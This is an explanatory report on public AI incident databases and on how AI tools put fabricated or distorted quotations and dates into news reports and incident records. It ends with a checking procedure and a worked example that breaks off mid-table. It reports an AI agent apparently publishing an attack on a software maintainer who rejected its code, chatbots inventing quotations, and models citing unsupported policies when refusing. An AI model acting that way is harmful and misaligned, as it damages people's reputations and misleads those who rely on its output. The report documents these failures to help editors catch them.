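# Keeping AI incident records accurate when the reporting itself uses AI

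## What an AI incident record is and who relies on it

An AI incident database is a public collection of accounts of events where an AI system harmed someone or came close to doing so. Entries might describe a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, or a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. The model for these databases is the crash records that aviation and road authorities have long kept. The *About* page of the AI Incident Database, the best-known such collection, argues that AI needs similar records so that developers can look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them.

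Most entries in these databases begin with a news article. Reporters now use AI tools to search documents, extract quotations and write summaries, and these tools sometimes invent a quotation or get a date wrong. If an editor copies the error into a database entry, a researcher or an official can rely on it without opening the article.

### Why the public record rests on news

Few laws require a company to tell the public when its AI system causes harm. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but not to the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). No EU body has a mandate to pool or publish those reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). A California law and a New York law that takes effect in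 2027 cover only the most serious events at a handful of leading developers, and neither requires developers to inform the public. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports. Companies also report few incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

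That leaves journalists, and to a lesser degree courts and regulators. Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into a database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, a trace must survive, the trace must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user gets through easily if it is widely shared online, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never get past the second filter. The funnel is an argument based on how the databases work, not a measurement, because nobody has a full list of AI harms to compare the databases with.

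AI incident databases depend on intermediaries for their reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public databases. Every incident had reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. Reports also take days, weeks or even months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026).

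### The two main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a source, and human editors decide what to do with it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), by AIID's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and its executive director, Sean McGregor, sets out the working rules. It defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. AIID calls a danger that has not yet hurt anyone an "issue" and keeps issues separate from incidents.

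The second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. AIM takes clusters of articles from a commercial news-tracking service, and language models sort them and write the entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

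The AIID and OECD definitions of an incident overlap but don't match. If a worker cuts the power to a robot just before it strikes someone, AIID counts the event as an incident because its definition includes near harm, but under the OECD's wording it appears to be a hazard. AIID's definition also includes the word "alleged", which the OECD's does not.

In spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID, against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Part of the gap exists because AIM stores some single events as several entries. Allmendinger and colleagues merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, excluded AIM entries without actual harm, removed duplicates, and counted 9,001 distinct incidents up to 6 September 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new AIID entries for May through July, and in September the database's home page,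 *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an Incident 1697. Incident numbers don't give an exact count, because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

Few people do the work behind the AI Incident Database (AIID). Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors sent in the rest. AIID credits Atherton alone with 3,336 report contributions and the next named person with 417. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what one editor reads and how carefully.

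### Inside one record

*Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database is a convenient example because nobody seriously disputes what happened. In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for a bankruptcy filing that contained citations an AI tool had made up.

| Field | What Incident 1558 holds |
|---|---|
| Title | "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors" |
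| Incident date | 9 April 2026 |
| Description | Three sentences: the faulty motion, the firm's admission that some errors were AI hallucinations, and its remedial response |
| Alleged developer | "Generative AI developers", a general class |
| Alleged deployer | The firm, its partner Andrew Dietderich, and the classes "law firms" and "lawyers" |
| Alleged harmed parties | The bankruptcy court, another law firm, the parties to the case, and several classes such as "clients of lawyers" |
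| Implicated systems | The firm's AI-assisted drafting workflow, and two general classes of system |
| Editor notes | A link to a document from the case |
| Editor | Daniel Atherton |
| Reports | Articles from Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* |

The three articles in the last row are the *reports*. A report is a source document attached to the entry as evidence, and it keeps its own headline, byline, date and text. The other fields make up the *incident record*, the database's own account of the event, which an editor writes from the reports. AIID's term for the record is "incident ID". One record can have many reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) states that AIID held 5,300 reports for 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, a little over four per incident. The number varies widely, and a 2011 case about defamation by autocomplete has 27. The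 *baseline report* is the first source editors use to set up a record, and they check the finished title and description against it.

The record differs from its reports because of choices an editor made. All three headlines are about the firm's apology or the discovery of the errors. The record is about the motion, and its date is the day the firm filed it, twelve days before the Reuters story. Atherton and McGregor explain this choice of date with an example that matches the case, in which a legal document stating that a motion was filed on 9 April is better evidence than the date of a later article. The developer field gives only a class because editors may not guess which company built an unnamed tool. The title includes "Reportedly", although the firm had admitted the errors and the guide's model title for this same case leaves the word out. Every record involves small judgements like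 these, and each depends on some sentence in a report being right.

### What the databases do not vouch for

Neither database's entries are guaranteed to be true. Atherton and McGregor write that AIID "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim"; it records what people have publicly alleged, and an entry's title is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause. OECD states that it "does not independently verify" the accuracy of the third-party information in AIM, and warns of errors and omissions. On AIM's front page, OECD calls it an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description because AIM tracks what news outlets publish about AI harm, not the harm itself.

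AIID words its records cautiously. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1609* (2026) states that ChatGPT "allegedly" discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before doctors treated him for a pulmonary embolism. The editor's note lists three dates separately: he reportedly entered hospital on 13 July 2025, the complaint in his lawsuit is dated 21 July 2026, and AIID created the record on 30 July 2026. Readers can tell from this that the account is a plaintiff's and that a court had not ruled on it.

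But readers can tell from "allegedly" only that the pastor may be wrong about the chatbot, not that a reporter's software may have changed what the pastor said. A small editorial team can reasonably decline to judge the merits of every lawsuit. Its more modest duty is to record accurately who claimed what, and AI-assisted reporting puts that accuracy at risk.

Errors of that kind come in two forms. A *fabricated detail* is a quotation, name, number or event with no source. A *distorted detail* has a real source but no longer matches it. Suppose a hospital states that its scheduling software delayed forty appointments, and a newspaper article reports that the software cancelled them. The article also quotes a nurse, "Helen Marsh", calling the system a menace, but no such nurse exists. The cancellation is a distorted detail, and an editor who finds the hospital's statement can correct it in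 a minute. The quotation is a fabricated detail, and it is harder to check because a failed search looks much the same whether a person is made up or merely obscure.

### From the event to the downstream user

A detail passes from the event to a reporter, then into an article, then into a record, and finally to a *downstream user*, meaning anyone who reuses the record. AI is the subject of the event, and people may also be using it as a tool at each later stage.

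A well-documented case at the reporter's stage began in February 2026, when the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about an AI agent that had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software. The story quoted Shambaugh saying things he never said. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) attributed the quotations to an AI tool, and the site later dismissed the reporter, as Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) confirmed. The editor called the quotations fabricated. But in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392*, which covers the affair, one of the story's authors reportedly explains that he mistook an AI paraphrase of the source's text for the text itself, which is closer to distortion. Outsiders often cannot tell fabrication from distortion until someone describes how the words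 were produced. The database records the original attack on Shambaugh separately as *Incident 1373*, and one of that record's six reports is Ars Technica's notice withdrawing the story.

AI can also be used at several steps between an article and the incident record. An outlet can have a language model rewrite or translate another outlet's story. Mengesha and colleagues found that some of AIID's contributors use language models and machine translation to cover sources in other languages. AIID's editors are also allowed to use AI, but they must open the source before relying on any quotation, date or link that a model supplies. In AIM, models write the title and summary.

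The method used to write an incident record can affect what it contains, as the Ars Technica affair shows. An editor wrote AIID's entry, which mentions the retraction in its title and lists one implicated system, ChatGPT. The AIM entry, OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), mentions the dismissal in its title and has a summary labelled "AI generated". It names two systems, ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code, so someone counting incidents by product would get different results from the two entries.

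AIID lists product developers, public relations managers, policy researchers and the general public among the users of its incident records. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and found that compliance teams in finance relied on news links shared by colleagues. An adviser on EU policy wanted a central source on changing risks to support updates to the AI Act's code of practice, and one safety researcher thought that classifications built on incident data might appear in legal filings. A wrong date or a false quotation could harm someone when incident records are used for purposes like these.

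Many of these users now read the records by machine. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a service for policymakers and researchers that uses language models to classify AIID's incidents. The service also rates the severity of harm, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page advises readers to treat the resulting patterns as indicative and to check them by further analysis. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model read each record together with the articles it cites. The program that Mengesha and colleagues built reads, by default, only the title, the description and the names of the alleged parties, so a mistake in an editor's summary would go straight into the count without being checked against the articles.

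Their program also used a *snapshot*, a dated copy of the database. It held 1,405 incidents, while their paper put AIID's total at 1,460. Corrections AIID makes on its live site do not reach copies people have already downloaded.

Journalists also use incident records. TechRound (2026), a trade news site, reported that AIID logged 346 cases in 2025. It took the figure from another outlet, Cybernews, which had sorted AIID's entries by type. AIID's editors had written those entries largely from news reports.

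## How AI tools put false details into news reports

Ars Technica's withdrawn story about Scott Shambaugh was a news report on an AI incident, the kind of source an incident database collects. The reporter responsible has explained step by step how the false quotations got into it.

### The Ars Technica case

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. He took the account to be an AI agent, meaning a language model set up to carry out tasks online with little supervision. A post then appeared on the account's blog accusing him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and on Friday 13 February Ars Technica ran a story about it by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor.

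Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints a statement in which Edwards explained what went wrong. He was working from bed with a fever and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's newest post to a draft from Thursday. He tried to extract word-for-word passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool did not process the post, which Edwards attributed to content rules, since the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's sentences, which went into his notes as quotation. He did not compare the notes with the blog before using them. The post was only a couple of pages long, as Aftermath points out, so the comparison would have been quick.

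The false quotations are bland, and a reader who knew Shambaugh's complaint would have had no reason to doubt that he wrote them. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one about "the boundary between human intent and machine output". Another has him warning that inaccurate content can become part of "a persistent public record".

Shambaugh at first suspected a different cause. His site blocks AI programs that collect web pages, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations, and that the model had made up plausible ones because it could not open the page. Edwards's account is first-hand and fits the facts better, because the block has no effect once someone pastes in the text. But his statement does not include ChatGPT's output, so outsiders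 cannot check how close the paraphrase was.

Readers, including Ars Technica commenters, noticed that the quotations were missing from the post the article linked to. Shambaugh wrote that the words weren't his and asked for a correction. Edwards says he asked his boss to pull the piece once he realised the error. The site took the article down that same Friday, and the link led to an error page when 404 Media's reporter later tried it. Aftermath objected that news sites normally correct a faulty story and leave it up. On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction note in which he said a review of recent work had found no other cases. According to Futurism, the site announced on 27 February that its internal review was complete, and a day later Edwards's staff biography was in the past tense.

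The story's headline also stated as fact that "an AI agent published a hit piece on someone by name". 404 Media pointed out that the available evidence could not show whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting on its own or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh thought it was obvious that an AI had written and uploaded the text by itself, but he left open whether a human had told it to retaliate. Nobody had claimed the account when he wrote that, though a later post on his blog is titled "The Operator Came Forward". Correcting the false quotations would still have left the article's central claim about the AI system unproven.

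### Why a request for exact words can return other words

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. It does this even when asked to copy a passage, whereas a copy-and-paste command transfers the characters directly. If the model's input includes the source and the request is clearly to copy it, the most likely continuation is usually the source's own wording.

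Models can copy text accurately when they are tuned for it. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026) tuned models to reproduce essays while inserting tags around the parts of each argument, then measured how much of the text had changed. Two old models, OPT and GPT-2, had average alteration rates of 0.89% and 0.23%. Llama-3's rate was 7.2%, but most of those cases were formatting failures such as badly formed tags. A reporter's conversation with a chatbot is much messier than the single task these models were tuned for.

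AI tools can introduce false quotations when a reporter doesn't clearly ask for the exact words. Edwards asked ChatGPT why another tool had refused a text, and explaining that calls for rewording. Reporters who ask for a summary with key quotations are asking for both rewording and copying in one answer. Quotation marks don't reliably show which parts are copied, because the model generates them like any other characters that tend to appear near a speaker's name.

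The model may also lack some or all of the source text because a site blocks it, a paywall cuts the article off after two paragraphs, or the source is a video without a transcript. It can still write a convincing sentence from the question, the speaker's name and its general knowledge of how such people talk.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests what models do when a lookup fails. Its 1,024 questions concern 16 kinds of fictional internal system, and each asks for an exact value that only a software tool can supply. The model calls the tool correctly, but the researchers return one of eight kinds of unusable result. The model can then report the failure or state a value anyway. The study counts invented values as fabrication, along with answers that repeat corrupted content or treat missing data as zero. Some models declined to give a value but cited a policy or permission rule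 that the tool's description didn't support, so a model's stated reason for refusing isn't reliable either.

The same study compared instructions meant to prevent this. The ones that worked told the model what it could do instead of answering. This suggests that reporters would do better with "if the page does not open, write PAGE NOT OPENED" than with "do not make anything up". However, the test used values from internal systems, so the result may not fully carry over to quotations from news pages.

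Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because of the way developers train and grade them. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by leaving the answer blank, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the scoring of the main existing benchmarks. They also argue that false statements arise during initial training wherever a model cannot tell them from true ones. Quotations present this difficulty because the wording of a sentence doesn't show whether a particular person spoke it on a particular day.

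AI tools sometimes repeat errors that are already in their sources. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the broadcaster that examined ChatGPT's answer thought the error probably came from those reports.

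### The errors by type

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* printed an AI tool's summary of a politician's views as a direct quotation. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling members who had switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports that a reader could not find the quotation in his March speeches and asked the paper's Canada bureau chief on Bluesky the next day where it came from. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May. Its spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest remarks, and that the tool had returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like a transcript. The spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

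The correction replaced the quotation with one from a speech in April, so the original report had the date wrong as well as the wording. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, adds that Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats" in that speech. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* records that the false version also ran in print, on page A7. The tool had supplied a link to the video, and watching it would have exposed the mistake, but the link probably made the transcript look more trustworthy than it was.

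AI tools can invent quotations and attribute them to real people. In *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, Desmarais (2026) reported that the Dutch newspaper *NRC* investigated the writing of Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor-in-chief, who was then a fellow in journalism at the publisher Mediahuis. *NRC* found faulty quotations in 15 of 53 pieces, and seven of the people he had quoted denied saying the words. Vandermeersch had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool to summarise long reports, then worked from the summaries. Months earlier, he had learned that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations but had not corrected them.

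Vandermeersch described the result as paraphrases that he should have labelled. One of the people he misquoted rejects this in *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), because a paraphrase needs an original and she had never said anything of the kind. He had attributed quotations to eight people as if they came from a journalism project, but she writes that none of them appeared in it in that role. She is right that "paraphrase" can make an invention sound milder than it was. Anyone describing such an error should ask to see the sentence that the writer supposedly paraphrased.

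Even the reports about Vandermeersch disagree on where the 53 pieces appeared. Desmarais describes them as articles for two Mediahuis websites, while CJR calls them posts on his Substack newsletter. Someone entering the case in a database would have to check *NRC*'s investigation or the pieces themselves.

**AI tools can alter the words of a real quotation or give it the wrong source.** Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* came out in May 2026. Within days, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen faulty quotations in the parts it had examined. Some had no source, including a passage credited to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre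 recognised only the first half of his quotation, although he thought the ideas fitted his work. A checker who searched only for McIntyre's opening phrase would have found it and might have approved the whole quotation.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an essay about the affair, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the total at 26. The book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He writes that dead links, false document identifiers and quotations without a source were easy to catch, but some errors that "read cleanly" survived. He also believes the AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a model can alter a quotation during editing even if the writer copied it correctly, and checking the research notes would not reveal the change.

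News reports can quote experts who don't exist. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, in outlets including Forbes, Vice and Tom's Guide. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) found no trace of her practice and no proof that she exists. Her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, removed her profile. Comparing the articles with the reporters' notes might not have revealed the problem, because the reporters may have copied her comments accurately.

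Sometimes the reporter is invented. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mishaps in the news, includes a column that the *Mississippi Free Press* published under the name of an author who did not exist. The outlet grew suspicious when the name on an invoice didn't match. A withdrawn article doesn't necessarily contain a false fact, however. The list also includes a series of articles that the Australian site Crikey removed because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, against the site's rules.

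Most of these cases involve quotations, because anyone can check a quotation by asking the person quoted. Dates, causes and sequences of events are harder to check, and they matter more to an incident record, which has fields for when an event happened and who was involved. The best examples come from AI assistants' answers to news questions, which journalists collected for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

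| Type of error | The assistant's answer | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | A Ukrainian minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said it |
| Wrong order of events | Police reopened a murder case after Peter Sullivan's exoneration (ChatGPT) | The new investigation began while his appeal was under way |
| False cause | Copilot implied that a row over an alleged Nazi salute led Elon Musk to resign as a presidential adviser | Copilot had run two separate matters together |
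| Changed legal meaning | A new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes (Gemini) | The law covered sale and supply |
| Out-of-date fact | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death | Leo XIV had succeeded him |

In the second row, every name is right and the investigation is real, but the order is wrong. The BBC journalist who rated the answer considered it unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

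In all four quotation cases, someone outside the newsroom pointed out the problem: Shambaugh and Ars Technica's readers, a *Times* subscriber or passer-by on Bluesky, a Dutch freelancer and *NRC*, and a *Times* media reporter. They could do this because the people quoted were easy to reach or had published the words in question. Incident reports often quote patients, employees or local officials whom few readers could contact, so false quotations from them are probably less likely to be discovered.

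### How often AI answers about news are wrong

The EBU study is one of the largest measurements of this kind. The BBC ran the first round alone in December 2024, and the second involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added slant.

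They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue, large or small, in 81%. Sourcing was the main reason for the well-known 45% figure. Significant sourcing problems, which include giving no source at all, affected 31% of answers. Gemini's rate was 72%, while no other assistant's was above 24%. Rates of significant accuracy problems were similar across the four assistants, ranging from 18% to 22%, with 20% overall.

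The raters found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained one. Gemini's rate was 20% and Copilot's was 4%. In an answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity invented a quotation from a trade union and another from the city council. It put the invented council quotation under the heading "Key Quotes", next to a real quotation that it had reworded.

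Error rates also depended heavily on the question. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A new AI incident is more like the earthquake, because early accounts conflict and the numbers change.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues about guessing, although a low refusal rate would be good if the answers were right.

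The percentages warrant some care because the raters had to judge which issues were "significant", and they worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants reuse. When the EBU published the results, it was also pressing regulators to enforce the law against AI companies (EBU, 2025). ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both of which their developers have since replaced. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in six months, though the samples were small (362 and 237 answers) and three of the four assistants had moved from paid versions to free ones in between.

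The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited them alongside a newer survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the closest thing to a 2026 successor to the EBU study. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They scored the answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around the most sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from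 one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the questions daily allowed Full Fact to detect answers that changed from one day to the next, which the EBU's single test could not do. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so the results provide little evidence about breaking news.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) examines answers that cite a real source but misrepresent it. Earlier tests mostly gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the source supported the claim. This one compares each citing sentence with the source and scores it on a five-level scale, where two or below counts as a failure. The middle of the scale covers cases that a yes-or-no test handles badly, such as an answer that drops a crucial qualifier or puts a claim in a context that changes its meaning. An incident editor meets the same problem when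 "the company is investigating whether its software caused the crash" becomes "the company's software caused the crash". Checking that the link to the company's statement works would not reveal the error.

### Why these are not error rates for journalism

None of these studies measured published news articles or incident records. The EBU's raters judged the answers an assistant gave to members of the public, before any reporter or editor had worked on them. They rated each answer as a whole, so the 45% is the share of answers that failed, not the share of claims that were false. An answer could fail because it lacked a link or a paragraph of context, which a reporter might routinely add. Reporters also use AI for other tasks, such as searching a long court filing, where the model has the full text and should copy details more accurately.

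Estimating a rate for journalism from the 12% figure requires knowing how often reporters take quotations from AI tools and how many of the faulty ones they catch. If they use AI tools this way in one article in 20 and catch nine errors in ten, about 6 articles in 10,000 would carry a seriously faulty quotation. If they do so in one article in four and catch half the errors, the number rises to 150. Both sets of inputs are guesses, and the results differ by a factor of 25.

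The newsroom cases can't fill the gap, because they include only errors that somebody caught. *NRC* counted 15 such pieces among Vandermeersch's 53, or 28%, but it did the count because a freelancer already suspected him. Editing also changes which errors remain. If Rosenbaum's experience is typical, checkers remove the dead links and obvious nonsense, and the false quotations that reach print mostly sound like the person quoted.

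## Checking a report before it enters the database

An editor has to compare an article with the reporter's sources to find a false quotation that sounds right. The main documented standard for vetting reports is AIID's editorial guide, now in a second version dated 1 October 2026. Most of its rules are about copying an article faithfully and describing it fairly. It has no step for tracing quotations to their originals, so editors who want that check have to add it themselves.

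A full check has seven steps: open the source itself, save a copy, find the primary document, match each quotation to its original wording, confirm the date, confirm that the source establishes AI involvement and harm, and word the claim no more strongly than the source does.

### Opening the source and finding the primary document

AIID's submission form can fetch an article's details automatically, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat the result as a draft and check it against the page. They also forbid using a search-result snippet as the report. Asking a chatbot to read the article is not a safe substitute for reading it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about a set of documents, and 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 13% for Google's NotebookLM and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, though each tool gave only 10 to 15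 answers.

The editor then saves the text, which Atherton and McGregor treat as preserving evidence. Editors may remove menus, advertisements and cookie notices, but they must not "silently paraphrase, normalize, summarize, or 'improve'" the story. Any obvious mistake in the article stays in the stored report, and the editor deals with it in the incident record. Atherton and McGregor advise keeping the original file when a page converts badly. Keeping it every time would be safer, because outlets sometimes change or remove pages, and a language model that cleans up the text may alter a few words.

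Next comes the search for a primary document. Atherton and McGregor rank possible baseline reports as follows:

1. A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable, public address.
3. A specialised or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

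Editors advise against using rewrites that add no reporting, screenshots of unknown origin, and primary documents that ordinary readers can't open or understand. Among sources of similar quality, they prefer the earliest one without a paywall. This makes records easy to check, but whoever wrote the earliest article had the least time to find mistakes.

With a primary document, the editor doesn't have to rely on the reporter's notes, which is where the Ars Technica quotations went wrong. But Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself when describing who was responsible. Court filings can also contain AI errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with made-up citations. A filing is good evidence that someone made an allegation on a certain day, but weaker evidence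 that the quotations in it are real.

### Matching quotations and dates

To check a quotation, the editor makes quotation marks, dashes and line breaks uniform in both texts, then searches the primary document for the full quotation. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the editor searches for each part separately. If there is no match, searching for three or four distinctive words may find the passage that the reporter reworded.

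*VetScore* (2026) measured how often excerpts that AI models supplied from veterinary sources matched the originals exactly. The rate was 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4, and GPT-5.4's rose to 93% once the test allowed for ellipses. Most of the failures were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, and the rest were fabrications. Incident editors could label failed matches with the same three categories, adding a fourth for paraphrases that change the meaning.

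Local papers can also print paraphrases as quotations. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) compared a *Suncoast News* article with the transcript of a Board of Commissioners meeting. They could not find most of the article's quotations in the transcript, and most turned out to be paraphrases.

A quotation can match its source exactly and still not support the reporter's claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), three small models backed medical claims with word-for-word quotations. Under a strict standard, the quotations fully supported only 36% to 79% of the claims, depending on the model. The editor should therefore read the surrounding paragraph, because the speaker may be describing a possibility or repeating someone else's accusation.

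Atherton and McGregor set an order of preference for dates. The date of the harmful event comes first, then the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode, then the earliest event in a series. The date of a lawsuit or investigation is a fallback, and the article's publication date is a last resort. Editors should copy the sentence that ties the event to the date into their research notes.

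When a report says only that an incident happened "last Tuesday", the editor needs the publication date to work out which day that was. Software reads publication dates from a page's metadata, which isn't always right. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of missing data from a global news index, 15.7% of records had a day but no time. For 2.9%, a web archive had captured the page before its supposed publication. A program can flag that contradiction, but a person has to work out whether the outlet changed the page or the software misread it.

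Some events have no exact date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. The editor has to choose a date and can explain the choice in a note.

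### Confirming AI involvement and harm, then choosing the words

An article about an AI company may not describe an AI incident. If a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of an ordinary access-control problem, AIID leaves the event out, since no AI component caused the exposure. Editors must also check that the source establishes that material was AI-generated. Someone's suspicion, evidence of digital alteration, or a flag from an unreliable detector does not establish this. Editors must check for harm too, because a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually a product error or an issue, not an incident.

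Paeth and colleagues point out that editors cannot determine some of these facts. News reports often don't identify the exact model or establish how many people it harmed, and nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. One classification scheme used with AIID handles this by marking each entry "known" or "potential" and storing the passage that supports it.

The wording then depends on the type of evidence. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event, they state the event directly but remain cautious about disputed causes or harm. They can also state a formal finding by a court or regulator as fact, naming the body where useful. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged".

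### A worked example

In the earlier example of an imaginary hospital, scheduling software delayed forty appointments. A local newspaper runs the headline "Hospital AI cancels 40 appointments" above an article with three quotations. The database editor finds a recording of a public board meeting and a written statement in which the hospital says that on 2 March its "AI scheduling tool" moved forty appointments to later dates.

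| Quotation in the article | What the editor finds | What the record may state |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital: "We apologise to the forty patients affected." | The same words in the statement | The hospital apologised to forty patients |
| Chief executive: "The system cancelled appointments and nobody was told." | In the recording: "The system pushed those appointments back, and some patients didn't get a letter." | The tool delayed appointments and, according to the chief executive, some patients received no letter |
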